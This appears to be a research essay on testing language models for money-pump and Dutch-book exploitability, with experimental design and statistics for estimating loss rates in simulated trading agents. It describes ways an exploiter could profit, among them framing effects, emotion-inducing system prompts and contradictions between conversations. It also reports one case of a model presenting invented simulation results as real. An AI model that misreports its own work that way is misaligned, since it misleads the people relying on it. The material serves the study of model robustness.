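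Reasoning may also lead a model to notice that the money isn't real. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen 3 (8B) to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote in its reasoning that an AI can't receive money and that it should answer "Indifferent", but then it answered $30. A reasoning model might accept a losing trade because it has concluded that the credits don't matter. The tester should therefore turn reasoning on and check again that the model prefers more credits to fewer.

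### Induced emotion

Tak and colleagues also tried to induce emotions such as fear and anger, either by telling the model to pretend to feel the emotion or by adding a vector to its internal activations. Both methods modestly reduced compliance with the axioms, and stronger versions reduced it more.

With reasoning on, instructions to act afraid or angry had a much larger effect on what Qwen 3 chose. When told to act afraid, it almost never gambled, even when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure amount. When told to act angry, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average.

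An exploiter who controlled the instruction could profit from that difference. If a gamble is worth $10 on average, an "angry" model might buy it for $11 and a "frightened" one might sell it back for $9. The exploiter would make $2 per round, even though the model's choices under each instruction were transitive. In the experiment, the instruction was in the system prompt, the opening text that the model's operator writes. A trading partner can usually only send messages, which may have less influence.

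### Telling a model to be rational

A cheaper intervention is to ask for rational answers in the prompt. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put sixteen questions from psychology experiments to twelve models from the generation of GPT-4 and Claude 3 and earlier. Six questions concerned preferences and ten concerned beliefs. The study didn't compare reasoning modes, but it did vary the prompt:

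| Addition to the prompt | Effect on rational answers |
|---|---|
| "Think of yourself as a rational investor" who uses expected utility | Up 4.3% for preferences and 3.3% for beliefs |
| "Think of yourself as a real-world retail investor" | Down 3.9% for preferences, no clear effect for beliefs |
| Rational investor, plus a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility | No improvement on three preference questions |
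| Rational investor, plus a summary of common human mistakes and an instruction to avoid them | Down about 29% on the same three questions |

The four-step procedure also required the models to write out their calculations, but this extra work did not help. Andrews and Sarkar got a similar result when they prescribed a counting procedure. Models trained to reason may do better because they choose their own method. However, the models that Bini and colleagues tested are old, and newer ones may follow a prescribed procedure more reliably.

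The models also labeled each answer as intuitive or analytical. On preference questions, answers labeled analytical were rational 40% more often. However, the label is the model's own description of its answer and doesn't measure how much computation the model did.

One of the questions, from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, could be turned into a money pump that needs no cycle among three items. In one version, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the other, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, you are choosing between ending up with $1,500 for sure and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first version and gamble in the second. An exploiter could describe the options as gains when selling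 the sure amount and as losses when selling the gamble, and charge a fee for each swap.

Bini and colleagues found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to the preference questions but more rational answers to the belief questions. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so for only one. If that pattern persists in current models, more capable models could be less vulnerable to Dutch books but more likely to make inconsistent choices when a question is reworded.

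### Sight of earlier answers

Filbry and colleagues compared probabilities from separate conversations with probabilities from a single conversation, in which the model could still see the earlier questions and answers. They used 30 scenarios based on real forecasting questions, ten for each of three coherence rules. The rules covered an event and its opposite, two wordings of the same question, and an event and a broader one that includes it.

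| | Separate conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Violations in over half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule | 10% of scenarios |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | As above | One scenario in 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | As above | Much lower than in separate conversations |

In separate conversations, Gemini gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. An exploiter could buy a contract from Gemini for $60 that pays $100 if Russia controls at least 70%, and sell Gemini a contract for $80 that pays $100 if Russia controls at least 75%. The exploiter makes $20 if Russia controls at least 75% or less than 70%, and $120 if the figure falls in between. Filbry and colleagues didn't offer any bets, so Gemini's loss is only implied by its forecasts.

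Gemini and Gemma contradicted themselves across separate conversations even with reasoning on, though Gemini's was at a low setting. Reasoning didn't make up for the missing context, because a model can't find out what it said in another conversation, however long it thinks. When it can see its earlier answer, a simple subtraction may be enough to give a consistent one. Andrews and Sarkar's result also suggests that shared context helps, since GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when it answered all its questions together.

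Filbry and colleagues counted every mismatch equally, so a model that gave 30% for one wording and 35% for another was recorded as violating the rule, even though random variation could produce that gap. Asking the identical question twice in separate conversations would show how much of the violation rate comes from chance. Models also had more opportunities to violate the rule about broader events, because each of its scenarios had six thresholds and therefore 15 pairs.

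A model can be consistent within each conversation and still contradict itself between conversations. In one conversation, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026, and in another it gave an 88% chance that China would not. If it had stayed consistent within each conversation, it would have valued a contract paying $100 in the event of a blockade or quarantine at $35 in the first and $12 in the second. An exploiter with access to both could buy the contract in the second, sell it in the first, and keep $23.

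### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

Goldstein argues that such contradictions are unavoidable, because a language model picks the answer most likely to follow a question and doesn't calculate the best answer. The argument for probabilities starts with two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely they are:

| Hypothesis | Model's confidence in it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
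|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. The model gives the most probable answer to each question, which is 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B". The last answer is 30% because hypotheses 2 and 3 agree on that figure and together have 60% of the model's confidence. If the model trades $100 contracts at these prices, it buys A for $30, buys B for $40 and sells "A or B" for $30. The payouts cancel, so it is certain to lose $40.

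A person with the same doubts could average the three hypotheses, which gives coherent figures of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for either. A reasoning model could write out the same calculation before answering, but its answers would match across conversations only if it came up with the same hypotheses and weights each time.

The argument depends on the assumptions that the model's answers to related questions reflect the same hypotheses, that the model gives no single hypothesis more than half of its confidence, and that each question is asked in a separate conversation. If the model picks answers at random in proportion to their probability, instead of always giving the most likely one, two competing hypotheses are enough to cause contradictions.

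One of three replies Goldstein considers is that the agent is the conversation, not the model. A single model would then produce many short-lived agents, each of which could be coherent, and Goldstein accepts that this is possible in principle. Filbry and colleagues' results fit this reply well.

Another reply is that the model may have coherent beliefs internally, even if its answers are incoherent. Researchers have trained programs that estimate from a model's internal activations whether it represents a sentence as true. Goldstein objects that these representations don't guide the model's actions the way beliefs guide ours. An exploiter doesn't need to settle this, because it trades only on the model's answers.

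The third is that the model might not be uncertain in the required way, or might answer related questions without drawing on the same hypotheses. Goldstein answers that either problem would make the model worse at predicting varied human text, which is what it was trained to do. This seems the weakest part of the argument, because developers also train chat models to give particular kinds of answer, which can concentrate a model's probability on a single answer. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, for example, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same forecast in all five runs for 95% of questions.

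The evidence on preferences also shows more variety than the argument allows. Chawla and colleagues estimated how many separate rankings they needed to describe each model's choices. For Gemma 4 (31B), they needed only one for moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, but about three for jokes. For OLMo 3 (7B), they needed nearly five for city populations. A model can apparently have one stable ranking on one subject and several on another.

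Wasson and colleagues tested whether any mixture of rankings fits the choices that models make without reasoning. A mixture fitted only 13 of their 60 sets of moral choices. This is compatible with Chawla and colleagues' result, because they tested the easier question of whether several rankings predict choices better than one. But a model whose choices don't fit a mixture isn't necessarily safe from money pumps. In 24 of Wasson and colleagues' sets, no single ranking matched the model's majority choices, so those choices contained at least one cycle. Each set covered seven moral principles, so a cycle could occur in any of 35 triples.

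Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system, and that keeping conversations short might therefore make AI safer. That would work only if the system couldn't carry information between conversations.

### Notes and ledgers

Many trading agents carry information forward. *Dissecting AI Trading*, a 2026 study of simulated markets, made a new call to the model in each trading period, with a prompt that included text the model had written for itself in the previous period. After three practice rounds, the model also wrote itself a set of trading rules. In this setup, the model has information about an earlier trade only if it wrote that information down.

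An agent's notes may also be wrong. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes six months of trading by two fleets of agents. Some agents recorded income from funding payments on a venue that made none. Agents that wrote to memory more often tended to earn less, with a correlation of −0.20. This doesn't show that taking notes causes losses, since an agent that is losing money may have more to write about.

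*Agentic Trading* (2026) argues that a trading agent's account record should be read-only to the model, with only the trading system able to update it. A tester should likewise give the model a read-only ledger. If the model kept its own, a failed test could mean either that the ledger didn't help or that the model filled it in wrongly.

### Code

The best evidence on tools comes from Filbry and colleagues, who gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Python environment. The task was to identify an invented protein from the results of experiments, given the exact statistical rules that linked proteins to results. In the hard version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to estimate it by simulation. In one case with four possible proteins and two results, the probabilities were:

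| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

When Gemini could not run code, it correctly chose simulation as the method, but it described a simulation it could not run and reported invented results. When it could run code, it wrote and ran the simulation. In an easier version with an exact formula, Gemma 4 (31B) got the right answer by reasoning alone.

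Code made Gemini's probabilities much more accurate but no more coherent, because the figures in the "reasoning only" column already add up to 1. Nobody could make a Dutch book from those figures, although a bettor who knew the correct probabilities would profit from them on average. Errors in updating can expose a forecaster to Dutch books across bets made at different times, and code might prevent some of those. But Filbry and colleagues measured belief updating and offered no trades, so their result doesn't show whether a model with Python would refuse a losing series of trades.

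Code would probably help less against a money pump than it did with the proteins. The arithmetic is simple, since three fees of 2 credits turn 100 credits into 94. The model has to detect that it is about to pay for an item it used to own, and a list of its past trades would show this. Code could be more useful against a Dutch book, where a model could use it to check a large set of prices for contradictions, but the model would have to start that check on its own.

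### An experiment that would separate the causes

A typical comparison between a plain chatbot and a full AI agent changes reasoning, memory and tools all at once. A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors, so that a tester can estimate the effect of each one and see how they interact. Here, the same model would receive the same trades under these conditions:

- *Reasoning* is off or on.
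- *Context* stays in view throughout, or the tester starts a new session for each offer and shows the model only its current item and balance.
- *Tools* consist of nothing, a read-only ledger of all earlier trades, or a Python environment.

This makes twelve combinations. The items, their names, the fees and the order of the offers should be identical in all of them. The share of runs in which the model completes a lap might look like this (all figures are invented):

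| Context | Tool | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | None | 40% | 30% |
| Reset | Ledger | 36% | 10% |
| Reset | Python | 40% | 28% |
| Kept | None | 30% | 8% |
| Kept | Ledger | 29% | 7% |
| Kept | Python | 30% | 7% |

Without tools, reasoning alone lowers the rate from 40% to 30%, and so does keeping the context alone. Together they lower it to 8%, although the rate would be 20% if their effects added up. In this example, reasoning helps most when the model has a history to reason about. The ledger makes a large difference only when the context is reset and reasoning is on. It then lowers the rate almost as much as keeping the conversation does, which would suggest that it works mainly as a memory. Comparing only the plain chatbot, at 40%, with the full agent, at 7%, would not show how these features affect each other.

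#### Keeping the conditions separate

Testing one condition can easily introduce another. A model with a Python environment could save a record of its trades to a file, so the tester has to wipe the environment whenever the context is reset. A model that writes a program before replying also does some extra computation, even with reasoning off. To check for this effect, the tester could add a condition in which the model can call a tool that returns nothing useful.

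Keeping the conversation reminds the model of its trades, but it also shows that the model has accepted every offer so far, which might make it more likely to accept the next one. The added length alone may also affect the answers. To check for these effects, the tester could add a condition that fills the conversation with harmless trades in unrelated items, most of which the model would accept. If the completion rate falls only when the conversation contains the relevant trades, seeing those trades protects the model. The tester should also record whether the model can see its earlier reasoning or only its earlier replies, because some systems delete the reasoning after each turn.

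Reasoning may change how a model interprets an offer, as well as how carefully it considers the offer. In *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), reasoning led most of the tested models to read "some" or "or" more literally. A model that reads "or" literally could think "keep Vek or take Tas" allows both, so the offer should specify that the model will hold exactly one tool.

The same study varied the amount of thinking, from none, to capped budgets, to letting the model stop by itself. A trade test could do the same to find out whether protection grows steadily with more thinking or appears only after a certain amount. Capped runs need a separate count of replies cut short by the cap, because Filbry and colleagues found that models sometimes gave half-finished answers when they ran out of budget.

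#### Choosing the trade sequences

The tester has to find cycles before the experiment begins, and the search method can bias the result. If the tester searches only with reasoning off, the experiment will include cycles that reasoning removes but miss those it creates, so reasoning will look more protective than it is. A fairer method is to search with reasoning off and on, draw half of the test sequences from each search, and use them all in every condition. The answers from the search shouldn't count as results, because some of the cycles will have appeared by chance and will vanish when the tester asks again.

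If cycles are rare, finding them may take many questions. Thirty items make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Asking about every pair in both orders takes 870 questions, and if 3% of the triples are cyclic, this yields about 120 candidate cycles. Many will share items, so they provide less independent evidence than 120 cycles among separate items would.

Finally, in each condition, the tester should repeat the three pairwise questions, with no fee attached, in a copy of the conversation from before the first offer. The answers would show whether reasoning removed the cycle from the model's preferences or only helped the model recognize a losing series of trades. In the second case, an exploiter who disguises the series better might still succeed.

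## From counts to a rate with its uncertainty

A trade test produces counts of offers, acceptances and completed laps, but a simulation needs a rate. The same counts give very different rates depending on what the tester divides by. The rate is also less certain than the number of runs suggests if many runs repeat the same offers.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a tester searches 50 sets of three items and finds a repeatable cycle in ten of them. For each of the ten, the tester runs four sequences of trades, each of which ends at the first refusal or after two laps. The results (invented) are:

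| What the model does | Sequences | Offers made | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first offer | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Accepts one offer, refuses the second | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| Accepts two offers, refuses the third | 4 | 12 | 0 |
| Completes a lap, refuses to start another | 6 | 24 | 6 |
| Completes two laps | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 84 | 10 |

The eight sequences with a completed lap come from only three item sets, which produced four, three and one of them. The tester could report any of these rates:

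| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offers accepted | 46 of 84 | 55% |
| Laps completed, out of laps offered | 10 of 48 | 21% |
| Sequences that end in a certain loss | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Item sets with a cycle where the model lost at least once | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| All item sets searched where the model lost at least once | 3 of 50 | 6% |

The 20% exploitability rate applies only to an exploiter who has already searched for cycles. One who picks an item set at random finds a cycle a fifth of the time and completes a lap in a fifth of those cases, which gives a rate of 4%. This assumes the model never loses on the other 40 sets, so the tester should run some trades on those too.

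The 55% acceptance rate is a poor input for a simulated agent because it combines offers from different stages. The model accepted 50% of first offers, 67% of the third offers it reached, and 25% of the offers to start a second lap. The rates per item set depend on how many sequences the tester runs on each set, since a fifth or sixth sequence could increase the number of sets with a loss but not reduce it.

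Published rates vary just as much depending on which violations and tests are counted. Song and colleagues found 11 violations in 600 tests, a rate of 1.8%. They checked for cycles in majority choices in 300 of those tests and found one, a rate of 0.3%. But seven of the 11 violations came from the 60 tests of Llama 3 8B Instruct, so that model's rate is 12%. All of these figures describe implied exploitability.

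The average loss also depends on which cycles are counted. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives an example of a shopper whose three purchases form five possible cycles. Three of the cycles are contradictory, and an exploiter could take 25%, 12.5% and 20% of the money spent in them. Echenique, Lee and Shum's index averages over only those three, which gives 19.2%. Averaging over all five gives 11.5%. A simulation that applied the 19.2% to every possible cycle would overstate the loss. The three contradictory cycles are also not independent pieces of evidence, because the longest one reuses a step from each of the other two.

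### When the model never loses

Many tests will probably find no losses, because most of Buchanan and Foster's models came close to perfect transitivity. The usual error bar is useless in that case. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the bar's width shrinks to zero when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, which wrongly suggests certainty.

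Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give an exact alternative for medical trials in which no patient suffers a side effect. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the p that makes this chance 5%:

> upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 100 sequences without a loss, the bound is 2.95%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives 3/n, or 3%. *Missing data as data* credits this rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

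An agent with a rate of 2.95% would lose about 295 times in a simulation with 10,000 sequences of offers, whereas an agent whose rate is set to zero would never lose. Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan a study. A tester needs 299 independent sequences without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

An upper bound is a cautious limit rather than a best guess. For a full range of plausible rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a simple Bayesian calculation. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, then after S losses in N sequences the rate follows a Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S) distribution. With no losses in 100 sequences, the mean of this distribution is just under 1%. The mean depends heavily on the starting assumption, and another common choice, Beta(½, ½), gives one about half as large.

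### Repeated runs of the same scenario

These formulas assume that sequences are independent. Running the same scenario (same items, wording and fees) ten times gives less information than running ten different ones, because the model tends to do the same thing each time, as GPT-OSS-120B did in Andrews and Sarkar's tests.

The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if they always agree. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the standard correction, which divides the number of runs by 1 + (R − 1)ρ, where R is the number of runs per scenario. For 20 scenarios run ten times each with a correlation of 0.9:

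> effective sample = 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 200 / 9.1 ≈ 22

If none of the 200 runs ends in a loss, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the loss rate. With an effective sample of 22, the bound is 13%. To lower it much further, the tester would need more scenarios, because even an unlimited number of runs in the same 20 would raise the effective sample only to 20/0.9, or about 22.2.

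A correlation of 0.9 is high but realistic. Zhou and colleagues had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744, and on average a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating the runs as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. The correlation may be different for trades, and it also depends on the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, because this changes the model's behavior and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repetition can't average out.

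When some runs end in a loss, the tester can calculate the uncertainty from the data. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each scenario and then square each sum. In the invented data above, the loss rate of 20% (8 of 40 sequences) has a standard error of 6 percentage points if the sequences are independent, and 11 points after clustering by item set. The 40 sequences therefore give about as precise an estimate as 13 independent ones would.

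This method fails when there are no losses, because the runs all agree and so contain no information about the correlation. Statistical agencies have the same problem with surveys. The CDC, the US public health agency, puts an effective sample size into the exact formula for its survey percentages, and describes the method as reliable near zero and generally conservative. But when the count is exactly zero, its statistics center uses the actual sample size instead and flags the estimate for review, according to a presentation published by the FCSM, a federal committee on statistical methods.

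Using the plain sample size for a trade test would give an overconfident bound of 1.5%. It is better to estimate the correlation from something that varies, such as whether the model accepts the first offer, or to assume a correlation of 1 and count each scenario once. With 20 scenarios, assuming a correlation of 1 raises the bound only slightly, from 13% to 14%.

### A separate rate for each scenario

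A single rate also hides the differences between scenarios. A hierarchical model estimates a rate for each scenario but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution, so a scenario with few runs borrows information from the others. Bowyer and colleagues use a version that can be written as:

> θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))
>
> yₜ ~ Binomial(nₜ, θₜ)

Here θ is the overall rate, θₜ is the rate in scenario t, and yₜ is the number of losses in that scenario's nₜ runs. All scenarios have nearly the same rate when the parameter d is large, but when it is small, the model almost always loses in some scenarios and almost never in others. The within-scenario correlation is 1/(1 + d), so a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a d of 1/9.

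If θ and d are known, the best estimate for a scenario is (dθ + yₜ)/(d + nₜ). Suppose θ is 20% and d is 5. A scenario with no losses in ten runs gets an estimate of 7%, one with no losses in two runs gets 14%, and an untested scenario gets 20%. In practice, the tester estimates θ and d from the same data, and the uncertainty about them carries through to every scenario's estimate.

Bowyer and colleagues compared several kinds of interval on simulated test results grouped into clusters. With little data, only the hierarchical model's intervals contained the true rate as often as they should. The comparison favored the hierarchical model because the simulated data came from that model. Real losses may not follow a beta distribution. For the 20 scenarios with no losses, fixing the correlation at 0.9 in this model gives an upper bound of about 11%, fairly close to the 13% from the effective sample.

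To include several versions of a language model, it is easier to work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

> log-odds of a loss = μ + aₛ + bᵥ + cₛᵥ

The term μ sets the overall level, aₛ raises or lowers it for scenario s, and bᵥ does the same for version v. The last term allows for a new version that fixes one cycle but keeps another. Each group of terms has a normal distribution, and the tester estimates its spread from the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for fitting models like this, with levels for the AI model, the subject area, the question and the repeated run.

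*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models generalize across human languages, fully specifies a similar model, but a trade test shouldn't copy its priors (the distributions the model assumes before it is fitted to data). The prior for the average log-odds has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, which centers the rate on 50% and gives only a 3% chance that it is below 1%. The prior for the spread between questions makes values above 3 very unlikely, but a within-scenario correlation of 0.9 requires a spread of more than 5. These priors may suit grammar tests, but when losses are rare and highly repeatable, they would push the estimated rate up and make it look too certain. The prior matters even more for the spread between versions, because a tester who has measured only two or three versions has little evidence about how much the next one will differ.

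### What to pass to the simulation

The tester should give the simulation many random draws from the fitted model, not its average rate. Each draw is one plausible combination of an overall rate and a spread between scenarios. The simulation should pick one draw at the start of each run and use it for all agents representing the same model version, because the uncertainty is about a single real model. It should then draw a rate for each scenario and keep that rate until the run ends.

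Suppose a simulation of 10,000 sequences takes its loss rate from the Beta distribution for 100 test sequences without a loss. If the simulation draws the rate once per run, nine runs out of ten will have between about 5 and 290 losses. If it draws a new rate for every sequence, the uncertainty averages out and every run will have close to 98 losses. The prediction would then look precise, even though the test sequences contained no losses from which to estimate the rate precisely.

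Keeping the scenario's rate fixed matters because an exploiter can try the same scenario repeatedly. Suppose one agent has a 5% chance of losing in every sequence, and another always loses in one scenario out of 20 and never in the others. Both lose 5% of sequences on average. An exploiter who tries ten sequences in one randomly chosen scenario has about a 40% chance of beating the first agent at least once, but only a 5% chance of beating the second. If it does beat the second agent, it wins all ten sequences and can keep winning by returning to that scenario.

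### Selection bias and fresh trials

A hierarchical model can't correct a rate that comes from the same answers the tester used to find the cycles, because some of those cycles will be accidents. Suppose a tester asks about 1,000 sets of three items once, and 60 look cyclic. The tester then repeats the questions for those 60 many times in fresh sessions, and the majority choices form a cycle in 25. The original 6% was too high because it included accidents, but 2.5% is probably too low because the first round may have missed some real cycles. The tester should therefore also retest a random sample of the other 940 sets. If two of 188 sampled sets are cyclic, there are probably about ten among the 940, and the estimate becomes 3.5%.

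The trades that follow are new data, so they give a fair estimate of how often the model loses on the cycles the search found. The bias returns if the tester reports only the item set, fee or model with the most losses. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) explains that a candidate is most likely to be selected when its result happens to be unusually high, so the selected result overstates the true value, and the ordinary interval around it contains that value less often than it should.

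The highest of many measured rates can be well above the true rate. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of losing in each of 50 scenarios, and the tester runs each scenario ten times. If the runs are independent, the worst scenario will probably show three or four losses, a measured rate of 30% or 40%. The 12% rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct may also be too high, because it is the highest of ten models' rates.

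The remedy is to choose the scenario from one set of trials and estimate its rate from another. With existing data, this means holding back part of it for the estimate, as *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) describes. A second set of trials is easier to get with language models than in medicine, because a tester can usually run more sequences. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the tester can't run more, and the only option may be a statistical correction such as the one in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024).

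What counts as a fresh trial depends on the claim. A cycle caused by a quirk of wording may recur whenever the tester repeats the prompt, and an exploiter who knows that wording can use it. To claim that the model has a cycle among the items themselves, the tester has to retest with new names and wording.

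## Setting the vulnerability of a simulated agent

To make a simulated agent lose money as a real model does, a programmer first chooses a rule for how the agent responds to offers. The programmer then works out which test records can determine the rule's parameters, fits the parameters to those records, and runs the simulation many times with different plausible parameter values. Choosing the rule deserves the most care, because three reasonable rules can match the same test result exactly and still predict losses that differ by a factor of six.

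### Three rules for responding to offers

Suppose a tester offers a model one lap of three swaps, and the model completes the lap in 72.9% of runs. In the simulation, an exploiter will offer the agent up to ten laps and give up at the first refusal. The programmer could write the agent in any of these ways:

- *Independent acceptance.* The agent accepts each offer with probability 0.9, whatever happened before. It completes one lap with probability 0.9³, or 72.9%, and two laps with probability 0.9⁶.
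- *Fixed types.* The program makes 72.9% of agents vulnerable and the rest immune. A vulnerable agent accepts every offer in the pump, and an immune one always refuses somewhere in the first lap.
- *Noticing the loop.* The agent accepts each offer with probability 0.9, but after each lap it has a 50% chance of noticing that it is back where it started. If it notices, it stops trading.

Adding up the probabilities of completing at least one lap, at least two, and so on up to ten gives the expected number of laps:

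| | Independent acceptance | Fixed types | Noticing the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes at least 1 lap | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| At least 2 laps | 53.1% | 72.9% | 26.6% |
| At least 3 laps | 38.7% | 72.9% | 9.7% |
| At least 5 laps | 20.6% | 72.9% | 1.3% |
| All 10 laps | 4.2% | 72.9% | Under 0.01% |
| Expected laps | 2.58 | 7.29 | 1.15 |
| Expected loss at 6 credits a lap | 15.5 | 43.7 | 6.9 |

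The formula rc/(1 − s), where s is the chance of completing another lap, approximates two of these columns. The value of s is 72.9% under independent acceptance and half that for an agent that may notice the loop. For a vulnerable fixed type, s is 1, so the losses continue until the agent reaches the ten-lap limit or its account is empty.

### Which records tell the rules apart

The first row of the table is the same for all three rules, so the completion rate from a one-lap test isn't enough to distinguish them. The position of the refusals helps only a little. Independent acceptance predicts slightly more refusals at the first offer than at the third, but immune agents could produce almost any pattern, because an agent with transitive preferences refuses whichever swap goes against its ranking.

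Longer tests help, but single long runs can mislead. Suppose the model completes each lap 95% of the time in half of the scenarios and 50.8% of the time in the other half. Overall, it completes the first lap 72.9% of the time. Of the runs that get that far, 79.6% complete a second lap, and of those, 85.2% complete a third. The rate rises because runs tend to end earlier in the scenarios where the model refuses more often, not because the model becomes more compliant as it trades. Within each scenario, its chance of completing a lap stays the same.

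*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) analyzes the same problem for agents that work on long tasks. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed the simplest model, in which every step has the same risk of failure, so success falls exponentially with task length. Ord later concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao shows that success rates from single runs can't establish a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

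Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance that two separate runs both succeed equals the chance that one run of twice the length succeeds. For the three decision rules, this gives:

| | One lap | Two separate one-lap runs of the same scenario, both completed | Two laps in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent acceptance | 72.9% | 53.1% | 53.1% |
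| Fixed types | 72.9% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| Noticing the loop | 72.9% | 53.1% | 26.6% |

The middle column shows whether the model's vulnerability is a stable property of the scenario. Comparing it with the last column shows whether the model changes as it trades. A tester therefore needs both repeated runs and runs of at least two laps.

The comparison assumes that the first lap of a long test is the same as a one-lap test. In four preregistered experiments, Zhao gave two open reasoning models shorter tasks and tasks with twice as many steps. In each experiment, the models were less accurate on the shared first steps when the task was longer. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. An unannounced trade script avoids this problem because the model sees the same text through the end of the first lap, however many laps follow. A tester who announces the whole sequence should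 run both lengths on the same items and compare the first laps.

A model could also become easier to exploit as it trades. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Accuracy per turn fell over time. When they edited the conversation history to contain more or fewer mistakes, models made more errors after seeing more of their own errors. Larger models without reasoning had the same problem, but recent reasoning models didn't. If trades work the same way, a model without reasoning that has accepted six bad swaps may be more likely to accept the seventh. The fitted rule should therefore allow acceptance to rise as well as fall after a lap.

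### Fitting the rule to test records

A regression can include all three rules as special cases. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) provide a template in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. In 84,540 runs with eight models, an agent chose at each of 20 steps between taking a reward of 1, which ended the run, and waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. They used the step number and the experimental conditions to estimate the log-odds of stopping at each step, among the runs that had reached it.

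About 6% of agents stopped and took the reward at the first step, and about 18% had done so by the end, so the risk of stopping at each later step averaged about 0.7%. A programmer who spread the stops evenly over the 20 steps would get the timing badly wrong. The pooled figures don't show whether individual agents became less likely to stop as they waited or whether the models most prone to stopping had already stopped. The second explanation probably accounts for part of the drop, because Bogdanov and colleagues describe GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 (8B) as models that tend to stop early.

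For a trade test, each offer becomes one line of data, and the event is a refusal:

> log-odds of refusing = α + λ × (1 if the offer starts a new lap after the first, otherwise 0) + uₛ

Here α sets the ordinary refusal rate, λ is the change after a completed lap, and uₛ is the difference for scenario s. If acceptances are independent, λ and every uₛ are zero. With fixed types, the uₛ are so far apart that the model almost always accepts in some scenarios and almost always refuses in others. An agent that notices the loop has a positive λ. In the worked example, the refusal rate rises from 10% to 55% at the start of a new lap, which makes α about −2.2 and λ about 2.4. A negative λ means that each lap makes the next one more likely.

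A short test can reveal little about λ, as the invented records in the previous section show. The model accepted 44 of 76 ordinary offers (58%) and two of the eight offers to start a second lap (25%), so the best estimate of its chance of stopping after a lap is 1 − 0.25/0.58, or 57%. But two acceptances out of eight are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 65%, so the chance of stopping could be anywhere from zero to about 95%. The uncertainty is greater still because the eight sequences came from only three item sets. To narrow the range, the tester needs more runs that complete a lap, which means choosing low fees and scenarios in which the model usually accepts.

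Sometimes the only records are totals, such as how much a fleet of trading agents lost each month. The programmer can then use approximate Bayesian computation, which draws parameter values from a starting distribution, runs the simulation with them, and keeps the values whose results resemble the records. In *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods*, Platt (2019) found that Bayesian estimation consistently outperformed methods that search for the single best-fitting set of parameters. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (2022) adds that a single best fit doesn't show how uncertain it is, whereas Bayesian methods produce a distribution of parameter values, which the simulation can sample from.

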